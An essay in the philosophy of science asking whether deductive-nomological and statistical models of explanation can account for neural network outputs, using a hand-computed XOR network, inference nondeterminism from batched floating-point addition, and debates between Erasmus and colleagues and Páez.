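# Whether deterministic causal laws can explain distributed neural networks

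## What is to be explained, and in what sense a neural network is deterministic

An artificial neural network is a computing system made of many simple units joined by connections of different strengths. Language models, image classifiers and speech recognisers are networks of this kind. Engineers run a training procedure that adjusts the connection strengths until the network's outputs come close to the desired ones, instead of writing the rules for turning inputs into outputs themselves. The result is a very long list of numbers that engineers can inspect but find hard to interpret.

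Philosophers disagree on whether the behaviour of a distributed neural network can be explained in the way physics explains a planet's orbit. On the positivist account, which goes back to Carl Hempel, to explain something is to derive it from laws and particular facts. A trained network seems to suit this account because it computes by fixed arithmetic. However, what it has learned is spread across many parameters, each of which serves many purposes. Some philosophers conclude that the network obeys no exact laws when it is described in terms of what its states mean. Mechanists look for parts, their activities and their organisation. Pragmatists hold that what counts as an explanation depends on the question and on how the answer will be used. Philosophers in all these groups have to say what they are explaining, and "deterministic" can mean several different things when applied to a network.

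### A network small enough to compute by hand

A network's weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. An activation is the value that a unit, or a set of units, takes while the network processes one input. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes the standard design, in which the units form an input layer, one or more hidden layers and an output layer. Each unit multiplies the activation of every unit that feeds it by the weight of the connection, adds the products and passes the sum through a simple function.

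One common function is ReLU (short for rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive number as it is and replaces a negative number with zero. With it one can build a complete network that has two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 or 1, two hidden units, h1 and h2, and one output, y:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2·h2

The four connections from the inputs to the hidden units all have weight 1. The connections to the output have weights 1 and −2. The constant −1 in the second line is a bias, a number that training also sets and that counts here among the weights. Only four inputs are possible:

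| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 − 2·0 = 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 − 2·0 = 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 − 2·0 = 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 − 2·1 = 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. Logicians call this function exclusive or.

A person can choose these weights by hand, but not the billions of weights in a large network. Training starts instead from random weights. The procedure gives the network an example, compares its output with the desired one, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this many thousands of times.

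One training step shows how the weights become entangled across examples. Suppose that training has reached the weights above, except that the connection from h2 to the output has weight −1.5. For the input (1, 1) the output is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, but it should be 0. The usual rule lowers each weight by a small step size times the error times the activation that passes through the connection. With a step size of 0.1 and the weights into the hidden units held fixed, the weight from h1 falls by 0.1 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.1, to 0.9, and the weight from h2 falls by 0.1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.05, to −1.55. The output for (1, 1) drops to 1.8 − 1.55 = 0.25, which is closer to 0. But the output for (1, 0) also falls, from its correct value of 1 to 0.9, because both inputs use the weight from h1, and later steps have to correct this.

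### Distributed representation

This sharing is called distributed representation. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) contrasts it with local representation, the simplest scheme, which uses one unit for each item. In a distributed representation, many units code each item, and each unit helps to code many items.

The small network is somewhat distributed. The unit h1 is active when either or both inputs are 1. The pattern (1, 0) over the two hidden units represents "exactly one", and the pattern (2, 1) represents "both". A different network computes the same four outputs with a local code. Let a = ReLU(x1 − x2), b = ReLU(x2 − x1) and y = a + b. Each input with output 1 now has its own unit, since a is active only for (1, 0) and b only for (0, 1). We cannot tell from the table of inputs and outputs which of the two codes a network uses.

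As Hinton and colleagues described it, a large network with distributed memory keeps no copy of an item that is not in use. When part of the item's pattern of activity appears, the network re-creates the whole pattern, because earlier training changed the weights to make it stable. Each weight helps to store many patterns, so a memory has no separate location. This also allows the network to generalise without a separate rule for doing so. In their example, a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. Training changes the effects of the pattern for chimpanzees, and therefore also the effects of the similar pattern for gorillas. If the network later learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, further changes can confine the effect to chimpanzees, provided that the patterns for all the apes have a part in common.

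They described distributed representations as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". Quite different kinds of content, such as mental images and sentence structures, would occupy different modules, and the code would be distributed only within each module.

Later writers used the term loosely, and the philosopher Tim van Gelder surveyed its uses in 1991. LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* describes his survey, which found that the word had several meanings. Sometimes "distributed" means only that an item's representation extends over many units. This explains why a network can lose a unit without losing an item, but a picture also extends over many points, and nobody would call it distributed in the relevant sense. Sometimes the word refers to coarse coding, in which each unit responds to a broad range of circumstances, the ranges overlap, and precision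 comes from pooling the units. Van Gelder thought a stronger notion was necessary and proposed superposition. Two items are superposed if the network uses the same resources to represent both. His thesis, *Distributed Representation*, also makes superposition the essence of distribution.

LibreTexts adds the objection that older symbolic models that define a concept by a list of features also reuse the same feature for many concepts, so superposition does not distinguish neural networks from all earlier models. This matters for the history of cognitive science but less for explanation, which is difficult because one part no longer corresponds to one content, whether or not other systems share this trait.

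Van Gelder also held that superposition comes in degrees, and an experiment by Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005) supports this. They trained a network with 16 hidden units on a logic problem, measured how local each unit's function was, and then removed the units one at a time. Removing a more local unit caused a more severe and specific deficit. How distributed a given network is therefore has to be measured, since it cannot be inferred from the fact that the system is a neural network.

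### Determinism, causation and law

The phrase "deterministic causal law" runs together three claims.

A system is deterministic if the same state always has the same successor. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) presents the interventionist view of causation, on which X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probability distribution of Y, while all other variables stay fixed. To intervene on a variable is to set it from outside. A law, or more cautiously a law-like generalisation, is a general statement that supports predictions about unobserved cases and does not merely summarise particular facts.

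A reel of film is deterministic even though its frames don't cause one another. If no two frames are alike, each frame is followed by the same frame at every showing, but painting over frame 100 doesn't change frame 101.

Next, suppose someone fills in a table of a million entries by tossing coins and never alters it. Looking up the same entry always gives the same result, and looking up a different one may change the result, so the table is deterministic and its results have causes. But someone who has read 999,999 entries still knows nothing about the last one, because no generalisation about the contents covers it.

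Laws can also hold without determinism or causation. The half-life of a radioactive element supports predictions about samples nobody has measured, although two atoms in the same state decay at different times. A falling barometer predicts a storm, even if nobody has read that barometer yet, but pushing the needle down does not cause one. Causation does not require determinism either. Smoking causes lung cancer by raising its probability, and many smokers never get the disease.

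In the small network, it is easy to mistake a regularity for a cause. When each input is either 0 or 1, h1 is 2 whenever h2 is 1. If we give the network the input (1, 1) and force h1 to 0, h2 stays at 1, because no connection runs from h1 to h2, and the output becomes −2. If we force h2 to 0 instead, h1 stays at 2 and the output becomes 2. Both hidden units are therefore causes of the output, but neither is a cause of the other. The network never enters these states without intervention, so someone who only observed it would not see these outputs.

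For inputs of 0 or 1, the statement "The output is 1 when exactly one input is 1" only summarizes the four cases in the table, although it looks like a law. We can test whether it holds more widely by letting the inputs take other values. The network's arithmetic still applies. For positive inputs with sum s, the output is s when s is at most 1, and 2 − s when s is greater. The input (0.5, 0.5) therefore gives 1, although neither input is 1, and the input (2, 1) gives −1, an output that the logical description does not provide for. A description at the level of meaning, such as "exclusive or", can thus be exact for the familiar cases and fail outside them, even though the network remains fully deterministic.

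### Three different things to explain

The explanandum is the thing to be explained, and the explanans is the set of statements that explain it. "Explaining a neural network" does not specify an explanandum. Thompson (2021), in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, points out that explanations answer why-questions about a particular phenomenon, and that an object or a system is not a phenomenon. "Explaining the brain" can at best be shorthand for explaining all the phenomena the brain takes part in.

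There are at least three things to explain about a neural network. One is a single output, such as why the small network gave 0 on this occasion, when both inputs were 1. The weights and the input explain that output completely, since 2 − 2·1 = 0.

Another is the network's standing capacity to tell inputs with exactly one 1 from all the others. Four separate calculations prove that it can do this, but they do not show how. A better answer is that h1 equals the number of ones, h2 rises above zero only when this number reaches two, and the weight −2 then makes h2 cancel h1 exactly. We can then also see what would go wrong if the bias or the weight −2 were different.

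Another fact to explain is that training produced this network. The network with the units a and b fits the same four examples without error, so neither the calculations nor the account of the capacity explains why a training run ended with h1 and h2. An explanation has to include the starting weights, the examples and the rule for adjusting the weights.

The same distinction applies to large systems. One can ask why a language model wrote a certain word, why it can answer questions about famous people, or why training on text gave it this ability. Thompson takes capacities, such as object recognition and reasoning about relations, as the long-term target for a science of intelligence. After an accident, a lawyer or an engineer may care only about one output. Explaining one of these three things does not explain the others. A flawless derivation of one answer follows one input through the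 network, and the next input may take another path. A good account of a capacity can also leave an unusual error unexplained.

Fodor and McLaughlin argued in 1990 that neural networks cannot explain systematicity, the fact that anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". They granted that one can train a network to handle both sentences. But one can also train a network to handle only one of them, so they held that systematicity in a network is an accident, whereas an explanation would have to show that it follows as a matter of natural law. They wanted to explain why the capacity is so widespread among human minds, which no account of a single network's weights could do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy judges their demand too strong because the symbolic models they preferred cannot meet it either. A programmer can write a symbolic system that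 recognises only one of the two sentences. This reply is fair, but a capacity of one network and a pattern across many systems still call for different explanations.

### Where chance enters

A chatbot asked the same question twice will probably give two different answers. This variation has several sources, most of them outside the network's arithmetic, so it does not by itself show that the network is nondeterministic.

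The most familiar source of randomness is sampling. A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the program turns these scores into probabilities. A separate step then draws one token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw departs from the most probable token. At temperature zero, the program always picks the token with the highest score, without a random draw.

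Even the draw is random only in a limited sense. Programs usually take their random numbers from a generator that follows a fixed procedure, so the same starting number, or seed, produces the same sequence of draws. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) distinguishes this kind of variation from numerical variation and variation between servers, which a fixed seed does not affect.

Those other kinds are puzzling because they persist at temperature zero. They begin with rounding. Computers store most non-integers in floating-point form, with a limited number of digits and an exponent. In a three-digit format, 1230 + 23.4 gives 1250, because the exact sum, 1253.4, is rounded to three digits. The order of additions can therefore affect the result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) illustrates this with eight numbers, four positive ones and their negatives, whose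 true sum is zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders gave 102 different totals.

The Thinking Machines Lab researchers trace the remaining variation to batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and its low-level routines, or kernels, add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Many engineers had supposed that the variation came from parallel hardware, because the processor's cores finish in an unpredictable order and so the sums accumulate in an unpredictable order. The researchers reject this explanation for the forward pass, the computation that leads from input to output, because repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor gives the same result down to the last bit.

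To test this, they gave the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large language model with openly available weights, 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 texts agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd token, in a sentence about Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". A difference in the last digit had been enough to change which token scored highest. Each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next, so one different token can change the rest of the text. When the researchers repeated the test with kernels that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

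The experiment used one model and one prompt, so it does not show how often answers vary in general. It is much stronger evidence about the cause, because the variation disappeared when the researchers changed how the kernels add. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) also calls the cause numerical rather than stochastic, and locates the risk at points where the two highest scores are close together.

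Removing the variation slows the model down, so operators who tolerate it gain speed but lose reproducibility. In the laboratory's own trial with a smaller model, 1,000 short requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary kernels and 55 seconds with the first version of the new ones. An improved version took 42 seconds, 61.5% longer than the ordinary kernels. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, adopted these kernels with an average slowdown of 34.35%.

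Whether a language model is deterministic depends on what is included in its state. If the system is the server and its input is the complete set of incoming requests, the same input always gives the same output. But the same prompt from one user can give different outputs, because other users' requests also affect the result and are left out of the description. The Feynman experiment is not a counterexample to determinism, because its 1,000 runs had the same prompt and weights but not the same complete state.

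Training is the remaining source of chance. The initial weights are random, and usually so is the order of the examples. Seeded generators produce both, so in principle an engineer can repeat a training run exactly. In practice, hardware timing can make the runs differ, though it doesn't affect the forward pass. Training also needs a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each weight, and one of its common operations lets processor cores add to a running total in whatever order they finish. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a widely used alternative avoids this but requires 40% more arithmetic in that operation.

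The seed affects which network training produces, whereas sampling and rounding affect what a given network does on one occasion. Both of the small networks have zero error on all four examples, so a training run that arrived at either would stop there, and the examples don't determine which one training produces. Their outputs can still differ on other inputs. For (0.5, 0.5), the network with h1 and h2 gives 1, and the network with a and b gives 0.

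According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Laakso and Cottrell (2000) trained networks with different structures on the same task and found strongly similar activation patterns, using similarity measures they had proposed themselves. This suggests that the task constrains what a network learns more than one would expect from the freedom in its weights. But the study varied the networks' structure and did not isolate the effect of the seed. Networks with similar activation patterns may also behave differently on inputs outside the task.

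### What determinism settles and what it leaves open

The weights, the input, the order of the additions and the seed of any random draw together determine a network's output. Somebody who derives a single output from these facts therefore does not need probability to explain it. Determinism also allows more controlled experiments on networks than a doctor could run on a patient. A researcher can run the same input again with one activation changed and attribute any difference in the output to that change.

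Determinism implies much less about a capacity. The table of coin tosses is as deterministic as any network, yet no general statement about its contents supports a prediction. So it does not follow from determinism that "this model gives the right birthplace when asked" is law-like, or that any statement about what the model's states mean is law-like. Large networks do generalise to inputs that were not in their training data, which is a reason to think they are unlike the table, but we know this from observation and could not infer it from fixed arithmetic alone. As to why training produced a particular network, determinism guarantees at most that the same start and the same steps would produce it again. We cannot infer from determinism whether a slightly different start would have produced a different network.

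Determinism also does not show that a complete description explains anything. Millière and Buckner argue that one could in principle write out a whole language model as a single enormous function, but that this description alone would be useless for explaining what the model does in specific contexts. Thompson argues more mildly that all the parameters and activations of a network are accessible, so if people still feel there is more to know, they must have some further goal, relative to which the network remains opaque.

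The small network is some evidence against the stronger claim. Three lines describe it completely, and most people who read them would say they understand why (1, 1) gives 0. If the same sort of description fails to explain a language model, the reason may be the model's size, or the lack of any link between its numbers and the terms in which people ask their questions. A positivist can add that a derivation is an explanation whether or not a human being can understand it. But on Hempel's account the derivation needs at least one law among its premises, and a network's weights are particular facts about one object.

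## Deducing an output from laws and weights

### Hempel and Oppenheim's schema

Hempel was already arguing in 1942 that explanations need general laws, and six years later he and Paul Oppenheim set out the demand as a general schema. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, start from a mercury thermometer that someone plunges into hot water. The mercury drops briefly and then rises quickly. The heat reaches the glass tube first, so the glass expands and leaves more room for the mercury, whose surface sinks. When the heat reaches the mercury, it expands more than the glass did and climbs. This account contains statements about the particular case, such as that the tube is glass and the water hot, and general laws about how glass and mercury expand and conduct heat. Together they logically imply that the mercury will fall and then rise. The general schema is:

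C1, C2, …, Ck (statements of particular conditions)

L1, L2, …, Lr (general laws)

therefore E (the explanandum)

They set four conditions. E must follow deductively from the other statements. Those statements must include general laws that the deduction needs. The explanans must be testable by observation or experiment, at least in principle. Every statement in it must also be true, a condition that later philosophers call factivity. An argument that meets all four is a deductive-nomological explanation, from *nomos*, the Greek word for law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* counts Karl Popper and Ernest Nagel among the model's advocates and calls Hempel's statement of it the most detailed and influential.

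Hempel and Oppenheim held that scientific predictions have the same form as explanations. We explain an event E if we know it happened and then find the laws and conditions it follows from, and we predict E if we start with the laws and conditions and derive it before it happens. They thought this difference was only practical, because whether E follows from the premises does not depend on when someone derives it. They inferred that an explanation is not fully adequate unless a person who had its premises in time could have predicted the event. "The car overturned because a tyre burst at high speed" fails this test because it states no laws and too few of the conditions.

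Hempel (1962), in *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, uses Galileo's work on cannon to illustrate the link. Gunners already knew from experience that a shot travels farthest when the barrel points up at 45 degrees. Galileo explained this by deducing it from his laws of motion. From the same laws, he also deduced that shots fired at angles equally far above and below 45 degrees have equal ranges, which perhaps nobody had observed.

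Neural networks also seem to separate prediction from explanation. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that a network may predict the result of an experiment even though no scientist can explain how it arrives at the prediction. The paper concludes that prediction is necessary but not sufficient for deep scientific understanding. Hempel and Oppenheim could accept this, because their claim was about predictions derived from laws, and a network's forecast of an experiment, much like the gunners' rule of thumb, is not derived that way. But anyone who has the weights and the input can calculate the network's own output on paper in advance, and the same calculation explains the output afterwards.

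### A mammogram classifier as the test case

*What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) makes the strongest case for applying the schema to networks. Its example is an 18-layer image network that researchers at MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital built to classify breast density from mammograms, because dense tissue is a risk factor for breast cancer. Of 58,894 mammograms from 39,272 women, the researchers used 41,479 to train the network and 8,977 to test it. In the test, it agreed with expert assessments on 77% of images when there were four density categories, and on 87% when there were two, dense and non-dense. In a clinic, agreement rose to 90% and 94%.

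Suppose the network classifies an image as dense. Erasmus and colleagues would explain this by listing every weight, the connections between the units and the numbers that encode the image, and deducing the classification from them. Their law-like premises are the way the weights produce the output and the rule that an image goes to the most probable class. The particular facts are the numbers for the image, though their summary also includes the output value. A positivist should leave that value out, because a premise that states the output makes the laws unnecessary to the deduction.

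The list for a network of this size would contain millions of numbers. Erasmus and colleagues reply with the indefeasibility thesis, which holds that adding complexity to an explanation does not make the phenomenon any less explainable. In a deductive-nomological explanation, a conclusion that follows from a law and some observations still follows if we replace the law with several more detailed laws that together imply it. For example, we can explain why a steel bearing moves across a table by saying that magnets attract metals containing iron and that somebody has brought a magnet close. Adding the distance, the friction and the laws of motion makes the explanation harder to follow, but it is still a deduction from laws.

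They conclude that engineers are using the wrong word when they describe a trade-off between a network's accuracy and its explainability. A more complex network may be harder to understand, but understanding depends partly on the reader, whereas the deduction holds whoever reads it. They define interpretation as making an existing explanation easier to understand.

Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, call this division between explainability and interpretability rather stipulative. Computer scientists work hard to make systems explainable, which suggests that the task is not trivial. They want to understand the model and its behaviour, and they do not usually start with an explanation that they want to interpret. This is a fair criticism of the vocabulary, but it leaves open whether the deduction meets Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions.

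### The deduction for the small network

The network that computes exclusive or is small enough to check by hand. We want to explain why it gave 0 when both inputs were 1. The premises are its three equations, h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) and y = h1 − 2·h2, and the fact that x1 and x2 were both 1. It follows deductively that h1 = ReLU(2) = 2, h2 = ReLU(1) = 1, and y = 2 − 2·1 = 0. We can test the premises by running the network, and they are true if we copied the weights correctly. Three of the four conditions therefore hold. The fourth is that the deduction must need a general law.

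### Whether the weights can serve as laws

In *Axe the X in XAI* (XAI is short for explainable AI), Páez denies that a network's list of weights contains a law. Hempel required laws to be general. A statement equivalent to a finite list of particular facts does not qualify, because laws are not "just conveniently telescoped summaries of finite sets of data". Each entry in the list, such as the weight of −2 on the connection from h2 to the output, is a particular fact about one network. Páez concludes that a trained model, which he describes as a custom-made artefact with a single purpose, contains nothing general.

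Páez is right about the weights but overstates his claim about the model. The small network's three equations hold for every pair of numbers, including pairs nobody has entered. Elsewhere in the same chapter, Páez himself writes that a trained model admits infinitely many input-output pairs and is therefore more like a law of nature than a singular fact.

Hempel and Oppenheim had already considered general statements about a single object. "Every apple in this basket is red" is not a law even if it is true, because its wording limits it to a finite number of apples and it does not follow from any wider law. They do accept a true general statement about how bodies fall on the moon as a derivative law, although it also mentions one object, because it follows from fundamental laws. By this standard, the equations of a particular network are law-like if they follow from something more general.

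A positivist can supply the more general premise by moving the weights into the conditions:

L: in any network of this type, each hidden unit has the value hj = ReLU(w1j·x1 + w2j·x2 + bj), and the output is y = v1·h1 + v2·h2

C: the four weights w are 1, b1 = 0, b2 = −1, v1 = 1, v2 = −2, x1 = 1 and x2 = 1

therefore E: y = 0

The general premise no longer refers to any particular network or weight. Astronomers derive a planet's position in the same way. The masses and starting positions are conditions, and the law of gravitation does not refer to any particular planet.

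But L may be only mathematics. If "a network of this type" means a function that computes these sums, then L is true by definition and no experiment could refute it. Hempel and Oppenheim allowed statements such as "A rose is a rose" to count as law-like, but they also wanted the laws in an explanation of an empirical fact to have factual content when taken together. L would be the only law here, so the repair fails on this reading. A definition also adds nothing to a deduction beyond what logic and arithmetic can supply.

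L becomes factual if it is about machines, for example if it is the claim that any processor of a certain design, supplied with a certain voltage and loaded with this program, these weights and this input, will store the number y at a certain place in its memory. An experiment could refute this claim. It also covers processors that nobody has built yet, and it follows from the laws of electronics and the design of the chip, so it is a derivative law like the one about the moon. The conditions have to be independent of the result. If we said only that a "properly working" processor gives y, and "properly working" meant giving the correct answer, L would again be a definition.

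Hempel treated geometry in the same way, counting its theorems as physical laws when somebody uses them to work out the height of a real pole. He and Oppenheim did not even take addition for granted. They described the claim that a water molecule's weight is the sum of its atoms' weights as an empirical generalisation, and relativity shows that it is not strictly correct. Addition inside a computer is not strictly correct either, because the machine rounds. Rounding makes no difference for the small network, since computers store small whole numbers exactly. For a large network, the law has to include the rounding rule, and the conditions have to include the order of the additions.

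Páez objects to bringing in the hardware because he sees no way to match the electronic events to the mathematical operations in the hidden layers. He also cites Juan Durán's argument that each run of a program uses a different set of physical elements. But engineers design the hardware so that its electronic events match the operations. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) describes how a range of voltages realises each digit, so many different physical states count as the same number. A law about what the processor stores can therefore hold for runs that use different transistors, just as a law about pendulums holds for both brass and steel ones.

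The repaired deduction thus meets all four conditions, but its law has little to do with neural networks. The law is that the processor does what the program specifies, which also explains the total in a spreadsheet. It also explains what a program returns from a table that somebody filled by tossing coins, with the entries as conditions. Everything the network has learned is in the conditions. In astronomy, a law and a few numbers explain many positions of a planet, whereas here almost the whole explanation consists of millions of numbers. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) similarly concludes that the full record of a network's computation on one input is a valid causal and mechanistic explanation, but that it provides no general laws and is not a good explanation.

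### Whether anyone can know the true weights

Páez also argues that nobody can verify the premises. He says we have no direct access to a network's hidden layers, and that very different weights can predict equally well. Statisticians call a model identifiable if a large enough training set would rule out all but one setting of its parameters, and neural networks are often not identifiable. Páez infers that we cannot tell which of many equivalent models produced an output, and so cannot write a true explanation of it.

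The small network is not identifiable in this sense. Swapping its two hidden units gives h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and y = −2·h1 + h2, which produces the same output for every input. No set of examples could therefore show which version a training run had produced.

Non-identifiability limits what we can infer from examples, but anyone who has the network can open the file and read that the weight from h2 is −2. The processor uses the numbers in the file, and we know what they are even if other numbers would have given the same output. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, separates explaining an output from explaining the weights by listing what may appear in the explanans. An explanation of a trained model's output may use the model and leave out the training procedure, but an explanation of why training led to these weights must include that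 procedure. Non-identifiability only makes it harder to explain why training led to these weights.

The objection has more force for people who cannot check the model's weights, such as a hospital patient whose scan the model classified or a customer of a company that keeps its weights secret. Hempel calls an argument of the right form a potential explanation, a true explanation if its premises are true, and a well-confirmed one if the evidence supports them. A deduction from secret weights can therefore be a true explanation even though the patient or customer cannot confirm it. Hempel and Oppenheim never required certainty, and they noted that nobody can be certain that an empirical statement is a law.

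### Whether the indefeasibility thesis is trivial or false

Páez's broadest objection is that the indefeasibility thesis is either trivial or false. If an explanation is the set of causes that produced an output, whether or not anyone knows them, every output has one and the thesis is trivial. If an explanation is a true text that somebody can write down, the thesis is false because, in his view, nobody can write one for a deep network.

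Erasmus and colleagues reject the idea that explanations are the causes themselves, for nearly the same reason as Páez. Networks would then be explainable merely because they exist, which nobody who asks for explainable AI means. Erasmus and colleagues use "explanation" to mean a text that scientists write. Their thesis is therefore false only if some network outputs have no true explanatory text. If a model's weights are recorded, such a text exists for each of its outputs, however long it may be.

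Páez gives a further reason to doubt this. Networks apply nonlinear functions, so the effect of one input depends on all the others, and he thinks the resulting web of influences is not suited to explanation. The small network is nonlinear too. Raising x2 from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 1 if x1 is 0, but lowers it from 1 to 0 if x1 is 1. Neither "x2 increases the output" nor "x2 decreases the output" is true in general, yet the output can still be deduced in three short steps. Nonlinearity makes it harder to say what one input contributes, but it doesn't create a gap in the derivation.

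The thesis also proves less than Páez and its defenders suppose. The thesis is that adding detail to a deductive explanation does not destroy it. This is close to a truth of logic, because a valid deduction stays valid when we add premises, but it does not show that there was an explanation to begin with. To show that, Erasmus and colleagues need the mammogram example, which works only with a general premise about machines.

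Páez also objects that these accounts explain single events and therefore cannot explain a whole model. He cites a footnote in which Hempel and Oppenheim admit that they have no solution to the special problems of explaining laws. But their paper does give examples of general regularities that follow from wider ones, such as Galileo's law of falling bodies, which follows from Newton's laws and the mass and radius of the earth. Likewise, one can deduce from L and the weights that the small network computes exclusive or for all four inputs. Without a solution to the problems in the footnote, though, we have no criterion for when such a deduction explains. This is a serious omission for a network, because four separate calculations show that it can compute exclusive or but not how it does so.

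### Valid deductions that do not explain

The standard counterexamples to Hempel's model are more serious than Páez's objections. Hempel reports one about a flagpole, which he got from Sylvain Bromberger. A vertical pole stands on level ground, and from a point on the ground 80 feet away, the line to its top rises at 45 degrees. By the laws of geometry, the pole is 80 feet high. This argument has the form Hempel's model requires, but the angle does not explain why the pole has that height. In a common variant, the height follows from the length of the pole's shadow and the position of the sun.

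A network allows the same kind of argument. Suppose each input is either 0 or 1, x2 is 1 and the output is 0. If x1 were 0, the output would be 1, so x1 must be 1. This deduction is valid, its premises are true, and it uses the general law. Yet x1 is 1 because somebody entered a 1, not because of the output. One can also deduce a weight. If h1 is 2, h2 is 1 and y is 0, the weight from h2 must be −2, but it has this value because of how the network was made.

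The natural remedy is to require that the explanans describe causes of the explanandum, so that changing them would change it. Hempel doubted that this could separate the good arguments from the bad. He wrote that, with the distance fixed, one can change the angle only by changing the height of the pole, so whoever changes the angle does change the height. This doubt does not apply to a network, because a researcher can overwrite the output with a 1 without changing either input, but cannot replace x1 with 0 and let the rest of the computation run without changing the output. Networks therefore show more clearly than flagpoles that the schema's conditions omit the direction of causation, which a law-based explanation of an output must include. Erasmus and colleagues concede that an account of explanation based on interventions may help here.

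The other well-known counterexample, from Henry Kyburg, concerns hexed salt. All hexed salt dissolves in water and this salt is hexed, so it dissolves in water. The argument is valid and its premises are true, but the hex is irrelevant. Erasmus and colleagues answer that irrelevant premises may make an explanation much worse, but it remains an explanation. They add that this worry doesn't apply to accurate networks, because their complexity is not irrelevant as the hex is.

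That assurance is too strong, because a complete list of weights explains an output partly with numbers that made no difference to it, and the schema has no rule for identifying them. If we add a third hidden unit, h3 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 5), to the small network and connect it to the output with weight 7, the unit stays at 0 for all inputs of 0 or 1 and changes nothing. Yet the full list of weights now includes the −5 and the 7. Even the original network has idle weights on some inputs. For (1, 0), h2 is 0, so the output would still be 1 if the connection from h2 had weight 5 instead of −2. Leaving out idle weights would also shorten the deduction, but whether a large network's deduction could become short enough to follow is a separate question.

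### Statistical laws and sampled text

Hempel added a second model for events that laws make probable but not certain. An inductive-statistical explanation combines a statistical law, which gives the probability r of one kind of event given another, with the fact that the second kind of event occurred. The conclusion does not follow deductively, and r measures how strongly the premises support it. Hempel required r to be very high, so that the event was to be expected. Erasmus and colleagues give a looser example, in which a BRCA1 mutation explains a patient's breast cancer because it raises her probability of having the disease.

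Erasmus and colleagues apply this model to a classifier's accuracy. The details of the training process serve as statistical laws and the training images as facts, and together they make it probable that the outputs are accurate. Páez replies that this changes the subject, since Hempel wanted to explain individual events. He adds that Erasmus and colleagues never show how details of training could be statistical laws. For a single output, he argues, the weights cannot supply a statistical law either, because a trained classifier does not behave stochastically. That leaves only correlations between kinds of image and kinds of output, which don't explain the output, since saying that a reliable cat detector will very probably recognise a cat only repeats that it is reliable.

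This objection succeeds for classifiers. Hempel treated the statistical evidence on smoking and lung cancer as support for the working hypothesis that smoking causes cancer under further conditions that scientists could not yet state. For a classifier with known weights, no conditions are missing, because we can deduce its classification of an image from the weights and the pixels. If we know only that it agrees with experts on 87% of images, we can expect it to agree on the next image, but we cannot explain why it does.

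Sampled text fits the statistical model better, because a language model's sampler follows a general statistical rule. Suppose the model scores three possible next tokens 4, 1 and 0, and all others so low that we can ignore them. At the standard temperature of 1, the program raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which gives 54.6, 2.7 and 1, and divides each result by their sum, 58.3. The probabilities are 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. We can deduce these numbers from the weights and the prompt. The statistical law is that the sampler picks each token with its computed probability. This law holds for any model connected to the sampler, so it doesn't just restate how reliable one model is.

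If the sampler picks the first token, we have an inductive-statistical explanation with r = 0.936. If it picks the second, r is 0.047, and Hempel's requirement rules out an explanation, although the law and weights are the same. Erasmus and colleagues would still call it an explanation, only a less successful one. If each of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.936, the whole passage has a probability of about 0.0013, so Hempel's model can explain nearly every word of an answer individually but not the whole answer. The model does better with frequencies. If we repeat the same draw 100 times, there is a probability of about 0.96 that the first token will appear between 89 and 98 times, which is high enough to explain such a result.

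The statistical law also depends on leaving out the seed of the random number generator. A program that uses a seeded generator is deterministic, so anyone who knows the seed can deduce even the improbable second token. Páez's objection then applies to sampled text too. The statistical explanation is useful to people who do not know the seed, or who want to know what the model tends to write rather than what it wrote on one occasion.

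### Explanation as unification

In *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, Prasetya accepts that complexity is not a problem for deductive-nomological explanation but points to Philip Kitcher's account of explanation, on which it is. According to Kitcher, science explains by deriving many different phenomena from the same few patterns of argument. A pattern consists of sentences with dummy letters in place of some terms, instructions for replacing the letters, and a note of which sentences are premises and which are conclusions. In Newton's mechanics, the letters stand for masses, positions, velocities and forces, and the same pattern covers planets, projectiles and tides. A set of patterns unifies better if it yields more kinds of conclusion, needs fewer patterns, and has stricter instructions about what may replace the letters.

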